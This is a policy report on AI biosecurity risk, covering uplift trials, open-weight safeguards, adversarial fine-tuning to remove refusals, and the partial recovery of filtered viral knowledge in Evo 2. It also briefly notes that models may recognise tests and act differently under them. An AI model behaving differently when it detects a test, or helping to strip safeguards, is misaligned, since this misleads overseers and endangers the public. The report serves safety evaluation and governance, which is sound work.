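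Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers, such as a disgruntled virologist, who would be far more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same chatbot. In exercises at Google and Anthropic, the companies' models generally sped up experts' research but confused beginners by leaving out detail, agreeing with them too readily and showing poor strategic judgement. In a 2026 Anthropic trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with the model and 0.37 without it, but the graders did not consider any of the plans fully workable.

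Actual use offers a little more evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the users were scientists. They may not have meant harm, since legitimate research can look much the same. The cases also aren't a representative sample, because a scientist's questions are more likely than an amateur's to be specific enough to trigger a monitoring system.

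A small improvement for experts could matter as much as a large one for amateurs. Suppose 1,000 amateurs wanted to attack, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of success, and ten trained biologists also wanted to, each with a one-in-50 chance. Doubling the amateurs' chances would add 0.1 expected successful attacks, and so would raising the biologists' chances by half. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate why a trial that recruits only amateurs can't settle how dangerous a model is.

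Identity checks are best at keeping out anonymous amateurs, but the models of 2025 gave amateurs little help in the laboratory, which also weakens the case for controlled access. Keeping amateurs out will become more valuable if newer models help them much more.

Few researchers have measured how much AI helps experts with lab work. METR's post, whose writer helped run Active Site's trial, explains that such studies will be much harder. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, there is no obvious way to score original research, and some of the results might be too dangerous to publish.

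### What later studies answered

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence at the end of 2024 and concluded that it did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Of the studies that compared a language model with the internet alone, one reported a "minor uplift" from Anthropic's Claude 3 but gave too little detail to judge, and the rest found no significant benefit. At least two of the four studies they listed involved the same contractor. They also argued that access to information is only an early step in an attack, and that nobody had tested how much it helps with later steps.

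Some of the writers worked at Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models, and Mistral publishes open weights. But they said the risk might be real and that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Their description of the evidence was fair when they wrote it.

Part of Peppin and colleagues' assessment is now out of date. Zhang and colleagues found that AI gave a large, statistically significant gain over the internet, so it is no longer true that language models offer nothing beyond a web search. Active Site tested the link between information and laboratory work, as Peppin and colleagues had asked, and the result mostly supported their caution. Lee and colleagues have begun to examine AI agents that operate biological tools, which hardly anyone had studied in 2024.

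The research they called for on the whole chain of an attack has not been done. Active Site left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the steps. No ethical experiment could include the final stages. Some of those stages are logistical, and AI models handle logistics well, so the trials could be missing ways AI helps that have little to do with biology.

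Peppin and colleagues worried about relying on one contractor, and a similar concern now applies to SecureBio. SecureBio wrote the virology test and ABC-Bench, its staff contributed to the study by Zhang and colleagues, and it produced the reanalysis of Active Site's trial and the essay on tacit knowledge. Its work looks careful, and it has published results that weaken the case for its own concerns about AI. But one organisation writes so many of the tests that the field would benefit from more competition.

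### Stronger safeguards before proof

Developers have acted before these questions are settled. In 2025 Anthropic applied a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4. The planning trial was one of the reasons, according to Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic's policy required these protections for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 met this threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology was similar to Anthropic's.

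In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 two months later, it kept the Level 3 protections and said it didn't know how its test results translated into real-world uplift.

When models scored below biologists on biology tests, developers could reasonably say that their models weren't dangerous. Models now outscore biologists on most of these tests. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but developers have lost their easiest way of showing that it is safe. Models are also increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour during a test is a less reliable guide to how they would respond to a real user.

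OpenAI has been trying harder tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes two of them. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. The other measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. Both are closer to a researcher's work than a quiz is, so they may give earlier warning of uplift for experts, but a simulation still can't show what a person would manage in a real laboratory.

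The time needed to run trials and build safeguards is another reason to act early. According to METR's post, a rigorous trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. Filters that detect dangerous biology questions probably took months to build. A company that started work on them only after a trial had found substantial uplift would have to withdraw its model or leave a dangerous one available until the filters were ready.

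METR's post adds that using filters early gives developers time to find and correct mistaken refusals before the filters become essential. That seems right for a hosted model, provided the company reviews its filters and relaxes any that are too strict.

The post proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. This schedule applies only to releases that a company can reverse, so a developer planning to publish a model's weights would need to run a large trial first.

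## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to consider how other people will modify the model, as well as what it can do at release. Most of the safeguards on a hosted model run on the provider's computers, so they don't protect downloaded copies. Refusals and gaps in the model's knowledge do carry over to those copies, and researchers have begun to measure how well they withstand modification.

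### Refusals in a downloaded model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge from an enormous body of text. A second, much shorter stage shapes its behavior and teaches it to refuse certain requests. This stage changes the model's answers far more than its knowledge, so a model that refuses to answer a question about a virus may well have the answer in its weights.

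Customers who use a model through an API can't retrain it as they like, and filters and human reviewers back up its refusals, though these sometimes fail too. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training, and people have already made thousands of such versions of open text models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but users don't have to turn them on.

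Refusals can also disappear by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. A hospital that adapts a model to its own notes might weaken them without noticing, and *Beyond the Binary* adds that standard tests often miss the change.

Faults are much harder to fix in an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from one website. A corrected version would reach only those who chose to install it.

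Refusals still do some good in an open model, since many people will use it unmodified. But someone planning an attack has more reason than almost anyone to remove the refusals.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of the model they could. Until then, developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do with an altered copy. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss in biology and hacking, and whether the altered model would be more capable than those people could already download.

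The researchers imagined an attacker who was skilled in machine learning and had at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took that role, using OpenAI's own training methods. They made a version of the model that almost never refused requests, trained it further on biology, and let it search the web. OpenAI did not release this version.

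The main comparison was with a version of o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, that also had no refusals. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It did well on written questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In further tests run with SecureBio, the two models were about level on average.

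Wallace and colleagues also compared the modified gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest, though often by a small margin. The comparison overstated gpt-oss's advance because the researchers had not given the other models the same extra training. On most of the tests, another open model already performed at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them.

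OpenAI judged this acceptable for two reasons, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that even the modified model stayed below the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Existing open models also came close to the modified gpt-oss on most tests.

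That second reason grew stronger during OpenAI's testing. At first the researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with it. So a release that might have looked like a modest advance over existing open models when testing began looked like hardly any advance by the end, although gpt-oss itself was no safer. Critics of the marginal-risk test worry about this rising baseline.

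OpenAI was unusually open to criticism of the study. It showed a draft and some unpublished details to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

Later evidence partly supports OpenAI's decision. In Active Site's laboratory trial, models of the same generation had little effect on how many beginners completed the work. But OpenAI could not have known this in August 2025, and the trial did not include trained biologists.

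### What this reasoning means for a stronger model

OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because the model was below the danger threshold and because people could already get something similar. A more capable model might meet neither condition. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology as a precaution. It could not have justified publishing that model's weights by arguing that the model was below the threshold.

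The same difficulty probably applies to leading open-weight models now. The best closed models surpassed o3 long ago, and the best open models are close behind them. A developer releasing such a model today might still argue that it adds little to what is already available. Every developer can make that argument except the first to reach a new level of capability, and being first may require only a small lead.

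Wallace and colleagues anticipated this, and wanted developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They thought that even small open models might reach that threshold if progress continued. Safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as models that resist harmful fine-tuning, and better defences across society.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can filter the training data by finding hazardous material and removing it before pretraining starts. The weights then lack that knowledge, so every copy of the model does too. An attacker can't recover what the model never learned just by removing its refusals, and has to teach it the missing subject instead.

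The best evidence that filtering training data can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained several language models from scratch, one on all the data and the others on versions without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. A more selective version, which used a second model to check suspicious documents, added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

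The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics. When they judged each possible answer without seeing the others, they did about as well as chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models largely resisted this, withstanding more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, whereas it quickly undid the added safeguards.

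This is a good result, but a determined attacker could go further. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least a million dollars to spend, and nobody knows how well the filtered models would resist that much effort. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them slow and expensive.

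Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information it receives after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the relevant passage was in their prompt, as it might be after a web search. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination they tested withstood every attack. They point out that a person who can search the web could find the same passage without a model. But a filtered model with a search tool could still help that person understand it.

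It's also unclear how far the result applies to the models people worry about most. The study's models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering, or whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. *Deep Ignorance* also tested the models with multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is only related to biological weapons, and did not measure how much the models could help someone in a laboratory.

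OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biological material, and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, but it did about as well. This comparison mostly tested the halving of the datasets, though Casper and colleagues treat it as a failure of filtering. A model can still learn a subject from half the data, especially if the data is repetitive. *Deep Ignorance* tested removing the material much more thoroughly, which may be why its results were better.

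Strictly filtering the training data also discards many harmless documents, and a vaccine laboratory may want some of the knowledge that a developer removes on purpose. Developers have to decide what to remove before a long and expensive training run, and may discover only at the end that they removed too little. To limit the effect on researchers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the hazardous material and give only trusted API users access to a separate database containing it. In principle, the public could then safely have the less knowledgeable model while vetted scientists had the full service.

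### What the Evo models left out

Developers of biological AI tools have tried the same approach with DNA. Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of genetic code, can predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences. Its weights, code and training data are all public. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) explains that the developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. According to NVIDIA, which helped build Evo 2, they also left out viruses that infect these organisms when training the original Evo.

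The exclusion left Evo 2 poor at predicting the properties of viruses that infect people, as *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) notes, though it did well on much of the rest of biology. Arc Institute made a stronger claim, that its team had ensured Evo 2 would not give productive answers about these pathogens. That was a reasonable description of the model as Arc released it.

Two later tests showed that the gap does not reliably last. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, summarises research in which Evo 2, after less than an hour of further training on a single chip, predicted excluded viral sequences nearly as well as some of the harmless material it had learned from. The researchers also found useful signals about viral mutations inside the model before any further training, and concluded that filtering had left some of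 the knowledge in place.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports a separate test with a similar but more cautious conclusion. Further training improved Evo 2's predictions for human viruses left out of that training. The model could also pick out variants of one such virus that escape the immune system, but only slightly better than chance (it scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers concluded that further training can restore these abilities "to some degree".

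Both tests show that leaving some viruses out of the training data is a fairly weak safeguard for an open biological model, and that safeguard will matter more as these models improve. Neither test shows that Evo 2 is dangerous. Wei and colleagues say its predictions are still too weak and unreliable for anyone to weaponize easily. When they had it predict the effects of mutations, the correlation with the real effects was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both tests measured prediction, which is easier than designing a virus that works.

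Filtering lasted much better in *Deep Ignorance* than in Evo 2, although the tests measured different things and their results are not directly comparable. One plausible reason is that, as Casper and colleagues suggest, filtering works best when it removes a whole field of knowledge and worst when it removes a niche within one. Evo 2 had learned the genetic code of a vast range of organisms, including the viruses that infect bacteria, and much of what it learned probably applies to the viruses left out of its training data. The missing data is also easy to find, which is why some researchers want access rules for pathogen data as well as for models.

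### The cost of removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has given the clearest public figures on how much this kind of removal weakens a leading open-weight model, though they cover hacking, not biology. It removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

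The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so Moonshot still published a model far better at hacking than K3. Moonshot deserves credit for releasing both scores, because reporting only the reduction would have made the model sound safer than K3.

One explanation for the small effect is that much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot had good reason to improve. Another is that Moonshot may have intervened only after pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as K3 and different mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably couldn't remove anything the base model had already learned. The figures don't show how easily someone with the weights could restore the lost ability.

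Hazardous knowledge could be easier or harder to remove in biology than in hacking, depending on the type of model. A general-purpose model can be very useful without knowing much virology, so its developer may be able to remove more hazardous biology than Moonshot could remove hacking knowledge. Removal is much harder for a specialised tool whose purpose is to understand viruses.

### Testing, staged release and holding weights back

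A developer can decide model by model whether to publish the weights. It can set its criteria before testing, then test the model with the modifications an attacker might make. If the model passes, the developer offers it through an API for a time and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. If the model fails, the weights stay private, although people may still be able to use a monitored version. *Beyond the Binary* recommends similar tiers of access.

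Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should meet a stricter standard than a closed one with the same abilities, because the developer can't add controls after release. They would also consider how well society can cope with misuse. By that logic, a model that is too risky to publish today might become acceptable once most DNA suppliers screen their orders. The developer could keep it behind an API in the meantime and test it again later.

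Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in stages, offering it through its apps and API in late October and publishing the weights on 4 November, less than two weeks later. That is long enough to find some obvious faults but much too short to learn anything about biological misuse, which would probably involve months of laboratory work. The model's safeguards are also on during this stage, so the developer sees how customers use the protected version but learns little about a modified copy, and someone who wants an unprotected model can wait for the weights.

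The delay is more useful to outside researchers, who can test the model, and to DNA suppliers, who can check whether their screening software recognises what the model designs. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) calls for rules on how to use such an embargo for biological models. It adds that testers should allow for what a model could gain from extra biological data, the weakness that later tests found in Evo 2.

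None of this helps if the developer has already decided to publish. Forkast reported that a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, published by British and American government testers on 23 July 2026, found that its safeguards had not stopped it from carrying out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot released the weights four days later, on the date it had announced. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 is closer to what supporters of the approach envision.

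Even a careful test can't establish the most anyone will ever get out of a model. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and a fairly small amount of specialised training data, and they did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They acknowledge that someone else might get more out of the model.

The result also becomes outdated, because the tools used with the model keep improving. The weights of gpt-oss haven't changed since August 2025, but the software that people can connect to it is better, and so are the biological tools that an agent can run. OpenAI can retest gpt-oss, but it can't do much about a bad result. A developer therefore needs a safety margin for future improvements, and there is no good way to say how large it should be.

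Most of the biology tests also measure answers to questions rather than success in a laboratory, and no test of a model can show how many people would misuse it. Developers who agree on every score could therefore still disagree about whether to publish the weights.

That leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever sets the criteria, currently usually the developer. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can consider a model too dangerous to publish while another releases a similar one after minimal testing. It adds that Meta published the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. If developers had to publish their criteria before testing and their results before release, outsiders could at least see that a company had broken its own rule in time to object.

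## Can access controls work for specialised biological models?

A company with a safety team can set criteria for releasing a model and test the model against them. The university groups that build most biological AI tools rarely do either. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveys 1,196 models released since September 2024, including the leading large language models. Only about 1% of the other models had a documented risk assessment.

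### Small models from university laboratories

Most of the models in the survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading language model. The smallest took roughly a day to train on a single chip. About one in five is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, most often the protein model ESM-2, which researchers have adapted into 58 other models. A research group can therefore build a useful tool on a small budget, and a regulator may not hear of it until the group publishes its paper.

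Epoch AI found published weights for about 23% of the specialised biological models it examined, although people often describe these tools as open-weight. It may have missed some, because it used a language model to extract most of the details from papers. But 58% of the models came with the code to run them and 46% with their training data, and only 3.8% were available solely through an API. Anyone with a model's code, its data and enough computing power can train an equivalent. That would be extremely expensive for a leading chatbot but may cost very little for a small protein model, so withholding only the weights gives much less protection for the protein model.

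Most biological models also can't refuse a request as a chatbot does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that they mainly work with sequences and structures, so a user submits a string of letters and never has to state a purpose. The review concludes that most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model, above all control of access.

### Why computing power is a poor guide to risk

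The US executive order of October 2023 tried to identify risky models by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers had to report to the government if training took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological data. The Trump administration has since revoked the order, but the idea of using a computing threshold has persisted because computing is much easier to measure than danger.

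The executive order's compute threshold works badly for biological models. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) shows this with two well-known tools. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, took 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train and would have been above the threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that don't exist in nature, took 2.14 × 10²⁰, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold. Rivera thinks that designing new proteins could create more hazards than predicting structures, yet the order would not have covered RFdiffusion.

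Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because a threshold low enough to include RFdiffusion would also cover many harmless models and still miss some capable ones. GEMME, for example, has only a handful of parameters but ranks tenth of 72 at predicting how mutations affect proteins. Rivera therefore wants governments to define the capabilities that would make a tool dangerous, and to regulate those.

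### Thirteen high-risk tools

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a survey of biological AI tools based on their capabilities in September 2025. They found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced to assess. The tools fell into eight categories, from protein engineering to vaccine design. They gave each of the 57 a score that combined what it could contribute to misuse with how mature and available it was.

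RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the high-risk tools (eight of the 13) were fully open source, which in this field usually means that the code, data and weights are all public. Most of the 57 had appeared in the previous 18 months (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*), so the list will date quickly.

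The eight open tools are a real problem, because nobody can recall them. But the proportion is less striking than it looks, because the score counted availability, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. The survey also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, which is a better indication of developers' behaviour. Developers of the more worrying tools apparently weren't holding them back any more than other developers were. A Red rating is also a judgement about capability and doesn't show that someone could make a weapon with the tool. As of September 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory.

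The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also reports that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. The figure probably comes from a database that Villalobos and Atanasov described in Epoch AI's 2025 *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*. They found safeguards in "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models, and noted that the most capable models tended to have more of them. Epoch AI's newer survey gives 3.2%, but more than half of the models with safeguards are leading language models. Without the language models, the share falls to 1.4%, or about 17 models.

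These percentages are probably not alarming, because most developers of biological tools likely have nothing to safeguard. Half of even the most advanced tools in RAND's survey needed no immediate action. Policymakers would learn much more from the share of the 13 Red tools that have safeguards.

### NTI's four risk levels

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out how a developer could decide who gets access to a new tool. Carter and Butchello wrote it for NTI after interviewing tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Sentinel Bio funded both this work and Epoch AI's two surveys, so the same funder supported much of the evidence and one of the main proposals.

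The developer first considers how far someone could misuse the tool. Three things can then raise its rating: training on new laboratory data that isn't public, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many kinds of organism. Ideally, biosecurity experts would make this assessment, but few university groups can get such help, so the framework includes examples that developers can compare their tool with.

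| Risk level | Example | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A general model of many organisms, not yet tested in a laboratory | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Redesigns one virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy | Identified users who also have a reason to need the tool | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
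| 4 (high) | Trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory results | Identified users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identified users who also have a reason to need the tool |

Developers of tools above the lowest risk level can use the checks meant for tools one level lower if they offer access through an API. For example, a university group without the resources to interview applicants for a medium-risk tool could offer it through an API and ask applicants only for their affiliation.

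Each level of checks adds to the one before. To identify a user, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. To establish that the user has a reason to need the tool, it might hold a video call or ask for government identification, then look for publications, conference appearances or an employer whose work fits. For a specific project, it would also check the plans, perhaps by asking for grant documents or contacting a colleague. Even these checks are lighter than those DNA suppliers often make when an order matches a pathogen. Suppliers' checks can include a signature from the buyer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello justify lighter checks at the lowest level by noting that a tool supplies only information, whereas a DNA company ships physical material.

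The framework allows a vetted scientist to download even a high-risk model, so it is not an API-only rule. At the top two levels, a licence would forbid sharing the model further. A licence lets the developer hold someone responsible for a leak but can't undo it, and every download creates another copy that someone could steal. Carter and Butchello suggest that developers could instead let users work with the weights on a protected system that blocks downloads. This seems a much safer default for the highest level.

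An API can also widen access. Biologists who can't program or don't have a suitable computer can do little with a file of weights, but a hosted tool can provide a simple interface and the hardware to run the model. Carter and Butchello therefore see APIs as a way both to reach more scientists and to watch for misuse. Even a simple count of each user's requests could reveal unusual behaviour.

### A fictional application

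Suppose a developer has built ColdFold, a tool that designs enzymes. It works on many kinds of protein, and some of its new designs have succeeded in the laboratory, so the developer cautiously rates it as medium risk. Suppose also that Rosa Quispe, who runs a two-person laundry detergent company in Bolivia, wants an enzyme that removes grease in cold water.

An applicant requests access to ColdFold through its API. Software confirms her email address and phone number, but her company is six months old and the reviewer has never heard of it. The reviewer looks at its website, sees that the company belongs to a trade association, and asks what she wants to make. Her answer is reasonable, and she gets access that afternoon.

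One weekend she asks for 50,000 designs, far more than usual, and the system flags her account. The reviewer sees that the designs are all variants of the same grease-removing enzyme. Quispe explains that she has booked a batch of laboratory tests, and the reviewer lets her continue.

Later she wants to download ColdFold and connect it to her own software, so she has to show why she needs the whole model. She holds up her passport on a video call and completes a short course on preventing misuse. She has no scientific publications, so the reviewer bases the decision on her company's work. She then signs a licence that forbids her to pass the model on.

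If the developer had rated ColdFold as high risk, Quispe would also have needed to document a specific project before downloading it. She is paying for the work herself, so she has no grant to show, and the only colleague who could vouch for her is her business partner. A large detergent manufacturer with the same plan could easily produce the paperwork. Quispe's access would depend on how flexible the reviewer was.

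A dishonest applicant could set up a similar website and give the same explanation. If they used the model through the API, the provider might still detect the deception from their requests, because a detergent company has no reason to design anything related to viruses. If they downloaded the model, nobody else would see what they asked it to do.

### Five levels for biological data

Another group of researchers would control the data that biological models learn from. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, made the case in *Science*, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* explains the proposed system of Biosecurity Data Levels in detail. The levels work roughly like this:

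- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data, which anyone could use as they do now.
- Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Users would go through managed access, and the provider would keep logs and limit how much they could download at once.
- Level 2 covers certain data on how animal viruses behave. Users would also need an accredited identity.
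- Level 3 covers data on what makes human viruses harmful. Users would need approval for what they planned to do.
- Level 4 covers data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones. Users would have to pass screening in advance.

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send in their code and receive only results that had passed a safety check. English researchers already study health records this way through a service called OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, the system could also stop users from removing the weights of models they trained there.

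One argument for controlling data is that it is harder to get than the other ingredients of a biological model. Many people can write the code and pay for the computing, but far fewer laboratories produce detailed experimental data on dangerous viruses, because doing so is expensive and takes expertise. Epoch AI also found that a lack of data seems to hold back biological AI more than a lack of computing does. A biological model performs poorly on viruses missing from its training data, as the Evo models showed, at least until someone trains it further.

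Data controls could also make open release safer. If attackers can't get the data needed to restore an ability that a model lacks, its developer can publish the model with less worry. This would help the many university groups that want to share their work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* makes this point, even though it proposes new restrictions.

But the proposed rules apply only to new data. The researchers who restored some of Evo 2's missing abilities used genetic data on 110 viruses that infect people, and much of this kind of data is already public, so the rules would not have prevented that test. They would do more to restrict data from future experiments that link changes in a virus to their effects, which the proposal considers the most important data for dangerous capabilities. The proposal acknowledges that this is an assumption, and some models already predict how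 well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone. If future models can learn most of what matters from sequences, controls on new experimental data will achieve much less.

In the United States, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for both privately funded scientists and those with government grants. This would avoid the main gap in the November policy on synthetic DNA. More than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference endorsed data controls in principle, though not these particular levels. Guerra of RAND similarly proposed, in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse.

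### Hosting costs and academic careers

A university group can publish a model by putting the files on a free website and leaving them there. If it offers an API instead, it needs servers, someone to maintain the software, and someone to judge applications for as long as people use the model. Rivera thinks most academic groups could not afford this, and doubts that they are equipped to decide which applicants to trust.

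NTI's case studies suggest that whether access controls can work depends largely on the institution. Staff at American national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they had the computers, lawyers and procedures they needed. Smaller organisations worried about legal fees, hosting and staff time. The obvious solution is for funders to pay for a shared platform like the one Shevlane suggested. Rivera proposes that the Department of Energy's national laboratories host any tools that turn out to need restrictions, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations has committed to a platform for its own tools.

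Even with free hosting, restricting a model's release would still harm a scientist's career. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, warns that these committees reward open code and open weights. Persuading them to value software at all took years, and most still wouldn't consider a restricted release comparable to an open one. A young researcher who follows NTI's advice could therefore lose out to one who ignores it.

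Many journals and funders also require scientists to share their data and tools. One group in NTI's case studies had built a restricted model of how epidemics would spread in the United States, and found few journals willing to publish results from it. But journals can make exceptions. *Science* published Microsoft's study of weaknesses in DNA screening, and the company set up tiered access to its sensitive data and tools. Promotion committees could likewise give credit for a well-run restricted release, which would cost almost nothing.

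Restricting a tool that people badly want and can afford to copy may produce an open rival that nobody monitors. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the model's code, which even the reviewers couldn't see, and users could submit only ten jobs a day. Researchers protested in an open letter that nobody could evaluate the model properly and that others would waste time recreating it. Scientists had already built an open version of AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind later let academics download AlphaFold 3's weights.

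### Poorer countries and vaccine research

Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed shared NTI's earlier concern that restrictions would hurt scientists in poorer countries most, and wanted reviewers to be flexible about what counts as evidence. One thought that a person should always assess applications, because an automated system would handle unusual cases badly. That is probably right, but human reviewers are slow and expensive, and flexible rules make them easier to deceive.

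Scientists abroad may be reluctant to rely on a platform run by the American government, and some researchers fear that giving their names would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. But a free API could give a small laboratory in a poor country a tool it could not run itself. Managed access might well reduce inequality for lower-risk tools. It would do the most harm for high-risk tools, since a small laboratory may struggle to document its project and plans.

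Vaccine researchers have particular reason to worry about data controls because they need much of the same information as an attacker. Data linking a virus's genes to how severely it affects people can help someone design a vaccine or a more harmful virus. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help in an emergency if officials acted within days. It wouldn't help researchers develop a vaccine before the outbreak, and data released in an emergency would stay public afterwards.

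Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may use some human genetic data, and scientists have complained that decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. The data proposal includes guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal to address these problems. Rivera prefers the system in NIH's All of Us programme, which combines genetic and medical records. Users complete the screening and training once, then describe each new project without applying again. A similar system for virus data would spare vaccine researchers most of the delay, but it would also give an insider with bad intentions more freedom.

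### The call for proportion

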